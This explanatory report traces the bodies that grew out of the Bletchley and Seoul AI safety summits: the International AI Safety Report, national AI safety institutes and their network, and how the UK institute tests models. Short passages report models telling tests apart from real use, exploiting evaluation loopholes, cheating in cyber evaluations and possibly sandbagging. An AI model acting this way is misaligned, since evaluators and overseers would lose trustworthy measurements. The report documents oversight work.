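# Institutions that came out of the 2023 and 2024 AI safety summits

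## Which bodies came out of the Bletchley and Seoul summits?

Commentators credit the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024 with three kinds of body: the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that researchers write for governments; national AI safety institutes, which test AI systems; and an international network of these institutes. At the summits, governments, AI companies and researchers discussed the risks of the most advanced AI. The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It hosted the second with South Korea on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly in Seoul and partly online.

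### Bletchley Park, November 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next year, governments in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China stepped up their work on the safety of such AI systems, according to *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (Brookings, autumn 2024). A week before the Bletchley Park summit, Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, argued in a speech that better chips and more computing power were driving AI forward at unprecedented speed, and that countries had to address the risks to get the benefits. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records about 150 participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They expected considerably more powerful models within a year and thought there was little time to act.

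Their subject was frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualified in 2023 may not qualify now. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter or writing computer code, while a narrow system does one. The definition comes from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the meeting's main text, which also covers narrow systems with comparably harmful abilities. The signatories worried about people deliberately misusing a model and about a model acting against its makers' intentions. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and wrote that the harm could be catastrophic.

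Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies to address them. The Declaration has no budget or deadline and did not create an organisation.

A smaller group went further on the second day, when ten countries and the European Union, without China, met companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta and agreed on a plan for testing. The plan relies on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from doing harm or helping someone else do it. An evaluator might, for example, give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. In pre-deployment testing,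 an outside body runs such evaluations before the developer releases the model. The governments wanted tests before and after release, covering national security and wider harm to society, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on the session.

The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, but no law obliged them to. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given the UK's new institute the early access they had agreed to. Some participants at Bletchley had suggested putting the voluntary commitments into law, requiring proof that a model is safe before release, and letting governments test models while developers were still training them. The participants left these proposals for later summits.

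### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit was deliberately smaller, and its organisers billed it as a "mini summit". They also added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and critics thought this diluted the agenda. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington research institute, thinks that criticism "has some merit", but CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* also counts the growing number of safety institutes and the agreement to link them as two substantive outcomes.

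That agreement is in two texts. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the European Union supported one another's efforts "to create or expand AI safety institutes". The same governments had backed the testing plan at Bletchley. In an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they said they also aimed to develop an international network.

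China is missing from both. Brookings found the reason unclear and suggested that Beijing may have been reluctant to join what it regarded as a Western-centred scheme. A simpler explanation may be that leaders adopted the Declaration at their own session, and the hosts, according to CSIS, invited China only to the ministers' meeting the next day.

Companies signed a text of their own, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen did so at first, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to do three jobs:

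- set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds;
- lay down what the company would do if a model crossed one.

In the extreme case, the companies committed not to develop or release the model at all. The full wording, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also allows the companies to change their approach as the science develops, as long as they explain the change publicly.

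Thresholds had been proposed before the Seoul summit. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which the UK government prepared for Bletchley, recommended setting them in advance, and OpenAI adopted a framework of this kind in 2023. Seoul added more signatories and a deadline. Brookings judged the commitments less specific than those the White House had obtained from American companies, which covered adversarial testing and the marking of AI-generated content. The Seoul text mentions both, but only in a list of good practices.

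### Three ties between a body and a summit

The International AI Safety Report has the closest tie to the summits, because the Bletchley summit commissioned it. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records that on 2 November 2023 the countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The UK's science ministry appointed Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the academics writing it, with an advisory panel of experts from the participating countries. An interim edition came out in time for the Seoul summit. Ministers there resolved to support further editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

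Governments agreed on the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit and launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The UK government's press release from Seoul, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, presented the agreement as a commitment to launch. The text that leaders had signed was weaker. It expressed a "shared ambition" and did not set a date or establish a secretariat. In San Francisco, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission adopted a mission statement, published by the Government of Canada as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), which refers back to Seoul. The Seoul summit deserves credit for the decision but less for the result, which required further work after the summit.

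The national AI safety institutes are tied even more loosely to the summits. An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI and advises on its risks, usually without power to regulate. The UK launched the first one at Bletchley. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* lists its three functions as evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research and passing information between national and international actors. US Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American institute on the summit's opening day, and CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counts the two institutes together as one of the meeting's major tangible outcomes. But no summit text ordered either government to act. Each set up its institute under its own authority, and some of the planning predates the summits.

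The same holds for the countries that followed. The signatories of the Seoul Declaration only supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand institutes, though Brookings reads the declaration as an agreement to create or expand them. The European Union has the weakest link to the summits, because its AI Office came out of its own AI Act and the EU only offered it as the equivalent of an institute.

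| Body | Summit | Kind of tie | Founding date | Present name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Report | Bletchley | Commission by the summit | November 2023 (commission) | International AI Safety Report |
| The Network | Seoul | Agreement at the summit, launch later | 21 November 2024 | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| UK institute | Bletchley | One government's announcement | November 2023 | AI Security Institute (AISI) |
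| US centre | Bletchley | One government's announcement | November 2023 (announcement) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Japan's institute | Between Bletchley and Seoul | One government's announcement | By May 2024 | AI Safety Institute |
| Singapore's institute | Between Bletchley and Seoul | One government's announcement | By May 2024 | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
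| South Korea's institute | Around Seoul | One government's announcement | Announcement by May 2024 | AI Safety Institute |
| Canada's institute | Around Seoul | One government's announcement | Announcement by May 2024 | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
| France's institute | After Bletchley | One government's decision | A French body took part in the Network's launch in November 2024 | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) |
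| EU office | Around Seoul | EU law; offered as an institute | By May 2024 | European AI Office |

Several of these bodies have been renamed. The UK government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The institute took the longer name in the table in 2026. The Network's members dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

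### Why a standing body counts for more than a declaration

Governments that sign a declaration can later ignore it with few consequences, and when the wording is general, nobody can easily show that they have. A standing body has staff who keep working after the summit, a budget that a government must decide to continue or cut, and output that outsiders can check. The UK institute started with £100 million and within a year had released Inspect, an open-source platform for running evaluations. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators that year.

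The companies' commitments show that even detailed promises can be hard to verify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54 per cent. Outsiders can easily check whether a company published its framework on time, but much of the wording was so vague that it was hard to tell whether the company was following it.

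However, staff and money do not guarantee output, and a government can weaken a body it has announced. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

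### Two assessments of the series

Brookings called the development of the institutes the most concrete outcome of the process. It counted seven countries with institutes by autumn 2024, and pointed to the American institute's agreements with its British counterpart, OpenAI and Anthropic, and to the start of technical cooperation with the EU's AI Office. But it did not think this was enough. The institutes were not regulators, and a network of them would make AI safer only if governments agreed on how much risk was too much and how to test for it. Brookings also thought the process was fragile, with an American election weeks away, and argued that it would succeed only if it stayed focused on safety.

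*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) also lists the institutes among the early achievements, but focuses more on what produced those achievements. It credits the format, which brought heads of government and company executives into the same meetings, and the regular schedule, which made each summit a deadline for commitments made at the previous one. For example, companies promised at Seoul to present frameworks in Paris. The paper adds that high-level attention gave safety teams inside the companies more influence.

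They still consider the arrangement improvised. It depended on each host's ability to organise a complicated event quickly, and the early hosts knew the subject unusually well. They therefore want a small semi-permanent secretariat, hosts chosen two years ahead, and annual summits with technical meetings in between. One track would deal only with the governance of advanced AI, and a second, with more countries, would discuss its benefits.

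The memo is partly an insider's view, since Bengio is one of its thirty authors and organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind it. Its deadline argument fits the company frameworks well, because the companies' promise included a date. It fits the institutes less well, because no summit had set their governments a deadline, though a summit did give ministers a reason to have something ready to announce. The difference between the two assessments matters in practice when a host loses interest in safety. If the value lies in the institutes, they can continue for as long as their governments fund them, but if it lies in the series of summits, new commitments should stop.

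France hosted a much broader AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complained that the summit sidelined the Report and left out any follow-up on the companies' frameworks. India called its February 2026 meeting in Delhi the AI Impact Summit and focused it on development and wider access to AI.

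## How is the International AI Safety Report made, and what has it achieved?

The International AI Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it could cause and how well the known ways of preventing that harm work. Its writers read what other researchers have found, judge how solid it is and summarise it for ministers and officials. They do not test models or run experiments themselves. They published an interim edition in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, with two short updates in between.

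### The mandate and the rules

The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement by the chair of the Bletchley summit, sets out the summit's terms for the Report. The academics writing the Report were to summarise the best existing research on frontier AI, identify where more was needed, and publish before the next summit. They were not to recommend policies or regulations.

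The UK government published detailed rules for the report in February 2024, in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They give most of the power to the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, who decides the scope, picks the writers and makes the final decisions on the text, including its wording. The rules applied to the interim edition and the first full one, and the UK planned to review them before any later report.

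Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a similar process for the second edition. Put together, the two accounts give this sequence:

1. The Chair sets the scope and appoints a writing group and a group of senior advisers.
2. The writers draft their sections, and outside specialists in each subject read the early drafts.
3. A combined draft goes to the senior advisers, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to a panel of experts whom governments have nominated.
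4. The secretariat collects the panel's comments, and the writers adopt the feedback they consider appropriate.
5. If the panel cannot agree on a point, the Chair decides it.
6. Panel members see a near-final version. Under the 2024 rules, a member who still disagrees can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

Governments can comment on the report through the panel, but they can't veto it. For the first full edition, 30 countries each nominated a member: the 29 that the chair's statement lists as represented at the Bletchley summit, plus New Zealand. The European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also nominated one each. Some members are officials, such as Canada's chief science adviser. Others work at universities, and Japan's nominee works at Sony. The report's second edition describes the panel's contribution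 as "technical feedback only".

More than 30 people wrote the second edition, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Bengio has warned since the launch of ChatGPT that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and as chair he has the final say, so his views could tilt the text. The main safeguard against this is his choice of colleagues. Geoffrey Hinton, who shares his worries, is a senior adviser, but so is Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Narayanan's collaborator Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers.

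The UK institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Bengio advises. Nine people at the UK institute and five at Mila worked on the second edition. The secretariat organises the panel, helps recruit writers and advises the Chair on making the text useful to policymakers. When the first full edition came out, the UK government (2025) said it would keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home, and a year later it was still doing so. Bengio has written that the UK agreed to give the scientists complete independence. Even so, the British government chose the Chair, owns the copyright and employs most of the staff, so the Report depends heavily on the UK's continued support.

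Companies did not review the interim edition. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, explained that he had left them out to avoid conflicts of interest. This was a drawback because companies do much of the research on their own models' risks, and he invited them to submit evidence for the next edition. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai among the reviewers. OpenAI joined the reviewers for the second edition.

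### The editions and their main findings

| Edition | Published | Experts | Panel members nominated by | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Risks of general-purpose AI |
| First full | January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | The same, with more on open-weight models and gaps in the evidence |
| Second full | February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities |

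The writers had about six months to produce the interim edition. It found that capabilities were growing quickly by many measures but that experts disagreed about what would come next. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. It also concluded that no existing method could give a quantitative guarantee that an advanced model was safe.

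The rules had set the full edition for the last quarter of 2024, but it appeared at the end of January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The International AI Safety Report drew attention to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little or no human supervision. It also has a separate section on open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of these models, so developers cannot recall a model after releasing it.

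The two updates came out in autumn 2025, the first in October. The writers said they issued the October update because the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the Chair. The second full edition followed in February 2026 and ran to about 220 pages.

According to the International AI Safety Report, leading AI systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. At least 700 million people were using such systems every week. Performance was still uneven, and a system that solved a hard problem might fail to count the objects in a picture. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

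Two of the findings are directly relevant to the testing that governments agreed to support at Bletchley. Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. It had also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Evaluators may miss a dangerous ability if a model behaves differently during testing.

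The writers thought that current systems could not escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working on their own. Readers might take a less cautious message from the publicity. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the report's Office of the Chair, said that AI could complete some software tasks that take a programmer several hours. In the report itself, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could *reliably* complete some tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Both statements can be true, because a model may sometimes complete a much longer task than it can complete reliably. An official deciding how far to trust an agent needs the shorter figure, while one worried about misuse may care more about the longer one, since an attacker can try many times.

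### How the assessment of biological risk changed

Researchers who study biological risk want to know about uplift, the extra help a person gets from an AI model, usually compared with what the same person could do with the internet alone. A model can provide a lot of information about viruses without giving much uplift, because much of that information is already public and making a weapon also takes equipment, materials and practical skill.

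In May 2024, the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that general-purpose AI did "not present a clear current threat" in biology. Few studies had measured how much AI would help an attacker, and their results were mixed. These studies had examined access to information, not laboratory work, although making and delivering a biological agent has historically required hands-on expertise. Some experts expected models that could process images and video to help with laboratory problems, but nobody had tested this. There was too little research for the report to assess chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

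By January 2025 the chapter "Dual use science risks" had become "Biological and chemical attacks". Bengio also added a note about events after writing ended on 5 December 2024. OpenAI had released early test results for a new model, o3, which was far better than earlier models at programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio warned that similar advances had previously brought more evidence of cyber and biological risk. But nobody yet had information on what o3 could do outside tests.

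A year later, the second edition cited a study in which o3 outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. This partly filled the gap that the interim edition had identified, since troubleshooting is part of the practical knowledge that people usually acquire in a laboratory. The second edition also reported that models could now give advice by video and audio in real time.

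The evidence on uplift remained mixed. Earlier studies had found either no effect or a small one that was generally not statistically significant, but they had few participants and tested models that were soon out of date. A newer study, published by an AI company, found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for steps in acquiring a biological weapon. Such tasks don't directly test whether someone could make a weapon, but researchers can hardly avoid using them. A realistic experiment could break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and publishing the results could help an attacker.

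Meanwhile, developers had begun to add extra protections, such as filters on what users can ask and what the model can answer, without waiting for proof that a model was dangerous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with such protections in 2025. Anthropic, for example, had not found definitive evidence that its Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's danger threshold, but it could not rule out that further tests would find some.

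The International AI Safety Report covered these decisions prominently, and its emphasis changed with them. In 2024 the lack of clear evidence for uplift was mildly reassuring, but by 2026 the lack of evidence against it had become a reason for precautions. This change did not mean anyone had shown that a novice could build a weapon with a chatbot. The report still included the view of experts who think equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures remain serious obstacles, and it described substantial uncertainty about the risk in practice.

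The assessment of cyber risk changed more, partly because researchers can study real attacks. The 2024 report found "no substantial evidence yet" that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. Models could break into a very insecure website, but they failed at longer tasks that required planning. By 2026, an AI agent had found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations. The 2026 report said that recorded attacks had increased, but that better detection could explain some of the rise. It also said it was not yet clear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

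### How the writers handle disagreement

The rules require the writers to state where experts agree and explain any disagreements. The writers mostly explain disagreements by setting out the competing views in the text. On employment, for example, some economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, while others think widespread automation could considerably reduce employment and wages.

The interim edition explains why experts disagree about severe risks. They often have different expectations about how fast AI will improve, what society will do to limit the danger and how well those measures will work. Two researchers can therefore accept the same laboratory results and still disagree about the chance of a disaster, and more results will not necessarily settle the disagreement.

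To make these expectations more explicit, the second edition uses forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies expert predictions, and four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress than today. A government can check whether its plans would work in each scenario, which is harder to do with statements about what "some experts" and "other experts" expect. Such statements also don't show how many experts hold each view, so a reader cannot tell an even split from a single dissenter.

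Panel members have used their right to object at least once. The interim edition ends with two objections from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He thought the tone was too negative and feared that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for more on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The contents pages of the two full editions list no section for differing views, though the rules also allow objections in footnotes.

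### A comparison with the climate panel

The UK government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, as an inspiration for the Report's rules. The IPCC and the Report both review existing research and leave policy to governments. They differ most in what governments can do to the text.

A government's nominee can comment on a sentence in the International AI Safety Report but cannot remove it. Governments have more control at the IPCC, where scientists write long reports and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates go through the summary line by line and must agree on every sentence, while the scientists check that the changes stay true to the evidence.

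Governments find it hard to disown an IPCC summary because their own delegates accepted it. But the IPCC's procedure takes time, and a delegation can hold out for softer wording. Full IPCC assessments come out years apart, which would be too slow for a field where an important model can appear between the last draft and publication. As Chair, Bengio can publish every year and keep a finding that a government dislikes, but governments have less of a stake in the result and readers have to trust him.

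The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that a council be able to amend a UN panel's text by a two-thirds majority. This would stop a single government from blocking a sentence but let a large bloc rewrite one, and Bengio's rules allow neither. If his rules had required unanimity, as the IPCC's do, the United States could have held up the February 2026 edition.

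### The United States steps back

Saif Khan, an official from the US Department of Commerce, sat on the panel for the interim edition and the first full one. The US still had a nominee after the change of president in January 2025. The July 2025 version of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on the panel's membership lists Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department. The second edition lists no American nominee, but the other 29 countries, including China, are all still represented.

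Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the second edition. He said the country had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. It is unclear whether American officials objected to the content or wanted less to do with international agreements. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

The practical loss is small. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and MIT helped write the edition, and the large American developers reviewed it. Backing the Report also commits a government to little more than nominating an expert and lending its name, and each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government.

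But if a government refuses something that requires so little, others will notice. Most of the leading developers are American, and the Report was supposed to give all governments the same starting point. China, by contrast, had no part in the Bletchley testing plan but has nominated a panel member for every edition. Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

### Who uses the Report

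Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their countries. In Australia, the industry department published the first full edition on its website. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) presents the report as information to support policymaking and names the Australians who contributed. This shows that officials thought the report worth sharing, but not that it changed any of their decisions. Australia's seat on the panel was vacant in July 2025.

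The summits have been the Report's most regular audience. The interim edition came out in time for Seoul, and the two full editions in time for Paris and Delhi. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the second edition and praised its treatment of model evaluations and of commitments that take effect once a model reaches a certain level of danger. He also tied AI safety to fair access to data and computing power, which matter more to India than they did to the hosts at Bletchley. However, the complaints about Paris showed that the Report can have an audience at a summit without influencing its outcome.

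The Report's effect on particular decisions is difficult to trace. Bengio's team makes no recommendations, so no one can count how many a government has adopted. A regulator who learns of a study from the Report may also cite only the study. For example, the companies' extra protections against biological misuse closely fit the Report's concerns, but the companies introduced them under their own safety frameworks, after their own tests. The Report records these protections but does not suggest that it led to them.

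There is a better case that the report has affected the debate. Bengio thinks the discussion was dominated by opinion and theory when he began in late 2023 and has since become much more mature. But he is judging his own project, and the evidence would have grown without it. Still, an official in Kenya or Chile can now read the same summary as one in London or Beijing, and can check it against its references. Few of these governments could produce a survey of this size alone.

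### Criticisms and replies

The Report's most obvious weakness is that it dates quickly. OpenAI's o3 results made parts of the first full edition out of date before it was published, and Bengio told readers to bear this in mind when they read its risk assessments. The second edition covers evidence from before December 2025, so a reader in late 2026 is using material about a year old. The writers responded by publishing updates between editions and adding forecasts. The updates help with new capabilities, but they help less where evidence takes a long time to produce. Laboratory studies of uplift, for example, may describe models that few people still use by the time the results appear.

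Another complaint is that the Report leans towards some risks at the expense of others. Seoighe raised an early version of this objection in 2024, and Bengio promised more on the environment and on unequal access to AI. The first full edition had sections on both, as well as on bias, privacy, copyright and the concentration of the market in a few companies. But Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition to emerging risks and dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. They argued that careful analysis is most valuable where the science is most uncertain, and that other bodies, including the UN's scientific panel on AI, cover the rest. Bengio co-chairs that panel (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

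This is a reasonable division of labour as long as governments read both. But uncertainty alone does not explain the choice of subjects. Bengio told Transformer that the use of AI to build monopolies or hold on to political power got too little attention. The report's first full edition had a section on market concentration, but the second edition's contents page lists none.

Critics can also object that the Report gives no policy advice. A minister may finish it knowing that models are improving faster than safeguards and still not know whether to require tests before release. The Report calls part of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. The Report describes this dilemma well, but it is not allowed to say how a government should resolve it.

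The reply is that this restriction makes such a broad panel possible. China, the European Union and the United States regulate AI very differently, and a text that recommended one approach would have lost some of them at the start. The American refusal in 2026 suggests that neutrality is not enough to keep every government, though it probably still helps with the others. In practice, the report also separates evidence from advice less strictly than the rules suggest. The interim edition ends by arguing that "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to spend money on the risks. The second edition presents using several safeguards at once as more robust than relying on one. Both passages favour a general course of action for governments without naming a law.

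Finally, much of the evidence comes from the companies whose products the Report assesses. The writers disclose this by putting an asterisk beside every reference that an AI company published, and beside preprints in which at least half of the authors work for one. Readers can therefore see where to be careful, but they may have no independent result to consult instead. In the chapter on biological risk, the one recent study that found substantial uplift has an asterisk, and so do the companies' accounts of their own risk assessments. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves. The Report's team cannot change that because it only reviews published work, but a government institute with access to the models can at least run its own tests.

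## What has the UK institute done since Bletchley?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests on advanced models, often before their developers release them. The British government launched it at Bletchley in November 2023, building on an existing taskforce. By February 2024 it had taken on 23 new researchers and begun pre-deployment testing, and by May its technical team had more than 30 researchers, according to the institute. It now has over 100 technical staff, and Business Standard describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

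### Powers, money and staff

The institute does research and cannot order a company to do anything. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked whether it would get statutory powers. The minister, Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That October, Lloyd (2025) answered a similar question in the House of Lords, also titled *AI Security Institute*, by stressing the institute's scientific research.

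The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham, who had just become prime minister, broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The move brought it closer to the prime minister, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet. But Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported a warning from the institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Losing staff is a serious risk for the institute because its researchers could earn more at an AI company.

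The AI Security Institute receives £66 million each financial year and has priority access to public computing power worth more than £1.5 billion. The government's latest Budget added £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (December 2026). That money must also help protect schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute will get only part of it.

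The institute's director is Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. One of the two research directors came from Google DeepMind and the other runs a laboratory at Oxford. The vice-chair, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Staff from AI companies know how those companies build and test their models, but the institute also has to judge their former employers' products.

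The institute's researchers study how far AI could help with cyber attacks and with chemical or biological weapons, and how well developers' safeguards prevent this. They also work on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, and on control, which means overseeing a model that may not behave that way. Those working on autonomy study whether a model could carry out AI research alone, copy itself or evade attempts to control it. Other teams study how AI could influence people's views and how society can prepare for its widespread use.

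### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after the UK and the United States declined to sign the final declaration at the Paris summit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would work more closely with the defence ministry's scientists and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

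Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Hogarth agreed that it had focused on security from the start, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. They were mostly right. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* still included the possibility that AI could undermine human control, which has little to do with crime or foreign enemies. Kyle repeated the concern in a letter to Parliament.

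The institute has also continued its research on society since it was renamed, publishing studies of how voters use chatbots for political information, how AI persuades people and how much it helps them at work. The main topic it dropped was bias, which made its remit narrower than the testing plan from Bletchley.

On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to use the company's technology for economic growth. A separate unit negotiated it, but one department was then responsible for both testing Anthropic's models and attracting its business.

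### How the institute tests a model

Developers give the institute access to their models before release under voluntary agreements, and it has separate research partnerships with companies including Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Developers decide which version of a model to supply for testing and may keep improving it afterwards, so a result applies only to the version the institute tested.

The institute then chooses tasks that match a particular risk. In 2023 its cyber tests were mostly questions put to a chatbot. As models improved, the researchers added capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Later they built cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a long series of steps. A test is useful only while some models still fail it, so the institute has to keep making harder ones.

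The AI Security Institute also estimates how long a human expert would need to complete its shorter cyber tasks. It timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and used specialists' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

Next, the testers try to draw out the model's full ability, a process that researchers call elicitation. A model can fail because a task is beyond it, but also because it had poor instructions, lacked a tool or ran out of time. Testers therefore give it a scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. They also set a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A higher limit gives the model more room to try, fail and try again. The limits vary widely between the institute's cyber tests:

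| Test | What the model has to do | Token limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Easier capture-the-flag tasks | Use a single skill at non-expert or apprentice level | 2.5 million |
| Harder capture-the-flag tasks | Use a single skill at practitioner or expert level | 50 million |
| Cyber ranges | Complete a chain of steps across a simulated network | 100 million |

The low limit makes it easier to compare new models with old ones and see the trend. But it understates what the new models can do, so the tests with higher limits are a better guide to how dangerous a model is today.

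To score a model, the testers run each task several times and calculate how often it succeeds, or how many steps it completes. A second AI model can grade answers that have no single correct wording, and the institute has published a statistical method for checking such graders. Researchers also read the records of what a model did. In July 2026 they reported finding cheating in all their cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute has tested ten methods of detecting it.

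The institute reports its findings to developers, who can use them to fix weaknesses before release. Within government, it informs ministers and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. It also publishes some of its results.

Ministers can act on these results quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, on 7 April 2026. Eight days later two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), warned British companies in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that models could now do work that had required rare expertise. A summary by the industry's trade association, techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, linked the warning to the institute's findings and stated that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months. In February the institute had made a narrower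 estimate, that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months.

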